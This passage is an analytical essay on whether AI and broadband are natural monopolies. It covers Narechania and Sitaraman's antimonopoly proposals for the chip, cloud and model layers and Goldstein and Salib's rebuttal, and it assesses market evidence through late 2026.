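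Congress and the FCC have shown little interest in Narechania's approach. By June 2025, when the FCC cut back its remaining cable rate rules, the law treated almost every cable company as facing effective competition, according to the Free State Foundation's *FCC Deletes, Modernizes, Streamlines Cable Rate Regulation* (2025). That partly reflects legal tests like the one Charter met, so it is weak evidence of how many households can choose between broadband networks.

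ITIF cites switching and profit figures for the whole industry, while Narechania relies on prices on particular streets. A company could earn an ordinary profit overall and still overcharge the fifth of its customers who have no alternative. But his 20% figure is out of date if 5G or satellite service now gives many of those customers a real choice. That depends on whether the service is cheap, fast and reliable enough at their addresses for the cable company to worry about losing them.

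Narechania's neighbour comparison could test ITIF's claim that the new technologies hold down prices. The claim is right if cable companies charge less where 5G home internet is their only rival than they do a few minutes away where they have none. If they charge the same in both places, the households with 5G still face a monopolist in practice. *Robust and Extensible Measurement of Broadband Plans with BQT+* (2026) describes a newer version of the plan-collecting software and applies it to ten providers, including a fixed wireless company, which suggests that much of the necessary data is obtainable. But some providers, such as Brightspeed, do not always show their plans online and tell customers to call instead.

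## How did he come to write about AI, and does his argument hold?

Narechania came to AI from the law of regulated industries. *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* appeared in the *Iowa Law Review* in 2022, the same year as his case for broadband rate regulation. In it he asks whether government rules for railways, electric grids and telephone networks would also suit machine learning, software that finds patterns in data to make predictions. He concludes that some of this software may be a natural monopoly, especially where it is expensive to develop and has strong network effects, meaning that each new user makes the product better for the others.

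His cost argument is that training a model takes an enormous amount of computing, but answering each question afterwards takes very little, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of answers grows. A second company would have to pay for its own training before it could answer anything.

The network effect comes from data. For example, the first route-planning app on the market could record where its drivers get stuck. Its developer could use those records to plan better routes, which would attract more drivers. A newcomer would have no drivers to learn from. Narechania argues that models which keep learning in this way "may gain an insurmountable lead".

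He then uses market structure to explain two common complaints about AI, that it collects too much personal information and that its results are often biased. A company without competitors has less reason to fix either problem. He proposes a traditional remedy, rate and service regulation. For AI, this would include limits on intrusive data collection and protection against "algorithmic redlining", where software treats some groups or neighbourhoods worse than others.

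Lack of competition explains the privacy problem better than it explains bias. A user who dislikes an app's data collection can switch if there is another app, but the people harmed by biased software are often not its customers. When a police force chooses a facial recognition system, the people the system wrongly identifies have no say, however many vendors compete for the contract, though quality rules could still help them.

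### What Sitaraman brought

Ganesh Sitaraman had already written a good deal about remedies for monopoly. He directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre on political economy and regulation. He and Anne Alstott wrote *The Public Option* (2019), about services that government provides alongside private ones, such as libraries and parcel post. The same year, he and two co-authors suggested a public option for AI in the *New York Times*. He also co-wrote a 2022 textbook on the law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law), which includes rules on separation, open access, interoperability and rates.

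Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) had a draft of their joint article by October 2023. They published a shorter policy brief that month, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and followed it with their Politico opinion piece. The *Yale Law & Policy Review* printed the final article in volume 43 as *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its footnotes cite Narechania's 2022 article for the natural monopoly argument and Sitaraman's books for public options and NPU law, which suggests what each of them contributed.

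Narechania's 2022 article was about individual applications. The joint article covers the whole AI supply chain, or technology stack, which he and his co-author divide into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application. It uses OpenAI's models, which at the time ran in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

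New applications appear constantly, but most depend on a handful of companies for the technology beneath them. Cloud computing, for example, has few providers because data centres are very expensive to build and customers find it hard to leave a provider once they have trained their staff on its system. Some businesses said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch. Providers may also charge "egress fees" to customers who take their data elsewhere.

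Narechania and Sitaraman worry most about companies that sell an essential input and also compete with the businesses that buy it. A cloud provider with its own AI model could charge rival developers more, or copy a successful product and add it to its own service. Microsoft's search engine might respond to a request for weekend plans by suggesting a video game that Microsoft owns. Microsoft has already threatened to cut off rival search engines that used its search data to train their own AI.

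They also expect political and security harms. A failure at one cloud provider could shut down dozens of applications at once, and a few model companies could gain great influence over what people read. These risks don't depend on a natural monopoly. Even if three cloud companies competed hard on price, a hospital that relied on one of them could be left with no backup when it failed.

### The comparison with broadband

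Narechania and Sitaraman themselves compare AI with broadband. They liken the question of whether one company should own both chips and cloud services to the old dispute over whether cable companies should open their networks to rival internet providers. They also credit non-discrimination rules with helping internet applications grow, citing Narechania's 2014 article with Tim Wu.

His work on DirecTV Now offers a closer parallel, though the joint article does not draw it. The FCC counted that streaming service as competition even though customers still needed the cable company's wire to watch it. Counting chatbots to measure competition in AI could be a similar mistake, because many of them may run on the same few companies' chips and servers.

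The parallel is limited because a household with one broadband provider has no alternative, whereas an AI developer can choose among three large clouds and some smaller ones. Switching later is costly, but a large customer can bargain before it commits.

### Why not leave it to antitrust?

Narechania and Sitaraman want to keep antitrust enforcement, but they don't expect it to be enough. One reason is that the Supreme Court has made antitrust cases harder to win. A plaintiff who accuses a company of predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive out a rival, must show that the company was likely to recover its losses later.

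In their most relevant example, smaller internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices to use its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply, which left them unable to compete. In 2009 the Court ruled for AT&T because the company had no duty to deal with them. A cloud company that overcharged a rival AI developer could make the same defence.

Lawsuits are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won in August 2024, but the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began. Private companies could also sue, but a developer may hesitate to sue the cloud provider that runs its product.

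They argue against waiting for AI to settle down before regulating it, citing the Collingridge dilemma: when a technology is new, regulators know too little about it, and by the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to resist them. They add that the basic structure of the AI industry is stable even though its products change quickly. Even so, their advice is more cautious than this sounds. For example, they are unsure whether joint ownership of chips and cloud services does more good than harm, and would accept not having a rule to separate the two for now.

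### Their doubts about open models

Narechania and Sitaraman are sceptical of the common expectation that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, will keep the market competitive. Their reason is that running an open model still requires chips and, at large scale, usually a cloud provider. Models also vary in how open they are. The Llama 3.1 licence required Meta's approval for applications with more than 700 million users, so the companies best placed to challenge Meta could not use the model freely.

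They also point out that companies release software for their own reasons. Google gave away the Android operating system and ended up sharing the smartphone market with Apple. Meta said that it was "not a charity" and expected to benefit from what others built with its models.

One of their examples weakens their argument. They write that Linux, a free operating system, has not challenged Windows or Apple's iOS at scale, which is fair for desktop computers. But Linux runs most of the world's cloud servers, and Android uses it. Open software did very well in the infrastructure layers that concern them most, although the companies that own the servers kept much of the profit.

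### The four tools

The article's antimonopoly tools go well beyond antitrust, and most of them work by setting the terms of the market in advance.

Industrial policy is the use of public money to build up an industry. Congress committed $52.7 billion to American chip production in 2022, and Narechania and Sitaraman want officials to consider competition when choosing who gets such grants. Otherwise the subsidies may strengthen the companies that already lead.

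Their main proposal from NPU law is to separate cloud computing from the layers above it. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so that they could not favour their own cargo. A similar rule would stop a cloud company from owning AI models or applications. A milder rule would let it own them but require it to give rivals equal prices and access. This would be harder to enforce because regulators would have to monitor the company's behaviour. Work on the idea continues at Sitaraman's centre, which published Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026) after he and Narechania had both commented on it.

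The government could offer a public option, its own cloud service for researchers and companies that can't afford the private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman insist that the government own computing capacity. If it only bought time from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on researchers' behalf, it would give those companies more business.

A cooperative belongs to its users, who have little reason to overcharge themselves. Universities, non-profit groups and government could jointly own a research cloud, for example. The cooperative is the least developed of the four proposals. The article says elsewhere that only countries and major companies can afford the data centres, but it does not explain how a cooperative would raise the money for them.

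In the policy brief, Sitaraman and Narechania also raised the idea of licences that limit who may enter the market, a tool the published article does not list. They suggested that these could prevent wasteful investment in models, much as entry limits might have prevented railway companies from bankrupting each other with duplicate lines. Such limits would also protect the companies already in the market.

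### The case against

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, answer both articles directly in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They argue that training costs are modest for a market of this size. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and that answering ChatGPT users' questions costs around $5 billion a year, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

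These figures are rough, but they help to separate two questions that the essay runs together. Write F for the cost of training and c for the cost of each answer, and suppose that c stays the same. Then

one company: F + cQ

two companies: 2F + cQ

The second line is always larger, so by the strict definition the market is a natural monopoly however small F is. Goldstein and Salib reply that once a factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to add output more cheaply. This argument applies less well to a model, because its owner can copy it to another data centre without training it again.

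Their better point is that duplication would add relatively little to the total cost. On their numbers, one company would spend $6 billion and two would together spend $7 billion, or 17% more. In the cable example at the start, a second network raised the total by 71%. Customers might gladly pay 17% more for a choice of supplier, so the cost test alone is a poor guide to policy. McNish (2026) proposes a five-part test for deciding which services to regulate as natural monopolies.

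The result depends heavily on what counts as a fixed cost. A training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, which also includes researchers, experiments and failed attempts. If all of that came to $10 billion, the second company would raise the total by 67%, nearly the same percentage by which the second cable raises its total.

Goldstein and Salib argue that followers avoid most of this expense. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has halved about every eight months, so a model that cost $100 million to train should cost about $12.5 million two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent even less, training V3 for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research, while OpenAI had spent over $100 million on the weaker GPT-4. The essay places this a year after GPT-4's release, but the gap was about 21 months.

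They also reject the data argument. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. Good problems matter more for this than many users. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise finds fears of monopoly through control of data overstated. This seriously weakens the case for the feedback loop in Narechania's 2022 article, at least for general-purpose models. It weakens the case less where the useful data come from customers and are hard to simulate, as with medical records. A different loop could also replace it, since a company that uses its best model to speed up its own research gains from being ahead even if nobody else uses that model.

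Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is useful. If a company can charge high prices for a few months before cheaper rivals catch up, it has a reason to invest in the next model. They fear that NPU regulation would replace this competition with one protected company whose prices and quality the government sets. That is a fair objection to the rate regulation in Narechania's 2022 article and to the licensing idea in the brief. It mostly doesn't apply to the joint article's main proposals, since separation and equal access are meant to let more companies compete.

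### How the argument stands in late 2026

Goldstein and Salib limit their analysis to general-purpose models. They agree that chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated, and accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could end up with much of the profit from AI. Narechania and Sitaraman see that possibility as a large part of the problem.

Sitaraman had already moved partway toward their position on models. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 post written after DeepSeek's breakthrough, he called the model layer "more competitive" than the layers below it, though he noted that even the newer companies had enormous resources. The market shares in the joint article date from 2021 to 2023 and are now out of date, but the later accounts from Sitaraman and from Goldstein and Salib show which parts of its description still hold.

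| Part of the stack | Joint article | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for the smallest chips | Only ASML makes them | Still only ASML in 2025 |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC 58.5%, Samsung 15.8% | TSMC still dominant in 2025 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia 80–95% | Nvidia leads, with AMD, Intel and Google challenging it |
| Cloud computing | Amazon over 30%, Microsoft near 20%, Google third | The same three companies in 2025 |
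| Models | One or a few likely for each type of use | Several strong companies, with open models months behind |

The claim that AI's industrial structure is stable has therefore held up well for chips and cloud computing, and less well for models. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but in 2017, when Google looked the obvious favourite, OpenAI was only a year or two old and Anthropic did not exist. The best open models are Chinese and still trail them by some months, which supports Goldstein and Salib's account of fast followers.

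A lag of a few months can matter a great deal to a company that wants the best available AI for programming or security research, though it matters little to someone who wants an email summarised. The faster models improve, the larger the gap in ability that each month of lag creates. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so rivals are further behind than a comparison of public products suggests. Matching an old model gets cheaper over time, but the cost of the largest training runs was doubling about every eight months by 2024, according to a data series that Goldstein and Salib cite.

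Low prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for its o3 model but only $1.25 for the better GPT-5 in August 2025. That drop is hard to reconcile with a monopoly today. But the leading companies were losing money, and companies competing for a market that only a few can win may also cut prices. Low prices would be stronger evidence if they lasted once investors wanted profits.

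This evidence fits the term "natural oligopoly", meaning a market with room for only a few suppliers, better than it fits the title of Narechania's 2022 article. TalksOnLaw uses the term alongside "natural monopoly" in its notes on his interview. Three or four frontier AI companies would match that description, and so would three large cloud providers.

It is harder to judge whether power in the lower layers spreads upward. In February 2026 OpenAI, long tied to Microsoft, raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon and Nvidia. Cloud and chip companies evidently compete to work with the leading AI developers, so those developers are unlikely to be shut out. But the deal also gave two dominant suppliers a stake in one of their largest customers, and so a reason to favour it over others. Integration can also have benefits, as the chips Google designed for its own use now give Nvidia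 some competition.

The people at risk may be well outside the AI industry. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) modelled an economy that imports AI and found that displaced workers could be hurt both when cheap AI lowers their wages and if suppliers with market power later raise its price. This result is theoretical, but it gives governments a reason to care about chip and cloud prices even while chatbots are cheap.

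All this makes equal-access rules for cloud companies easier to defend than price regulation for models. OpenAI and Anthropic can negotiate with several suppliers eager for their business, but a start-up with twenty employees accepts the listed terms, and a cloud company could most easily overcharge or copy a customer like that. To find out whether that happens, regulators could start by comparing what the three large clouds charge small AI developers with what they charge their own AI divisions and the developers they have invested in.
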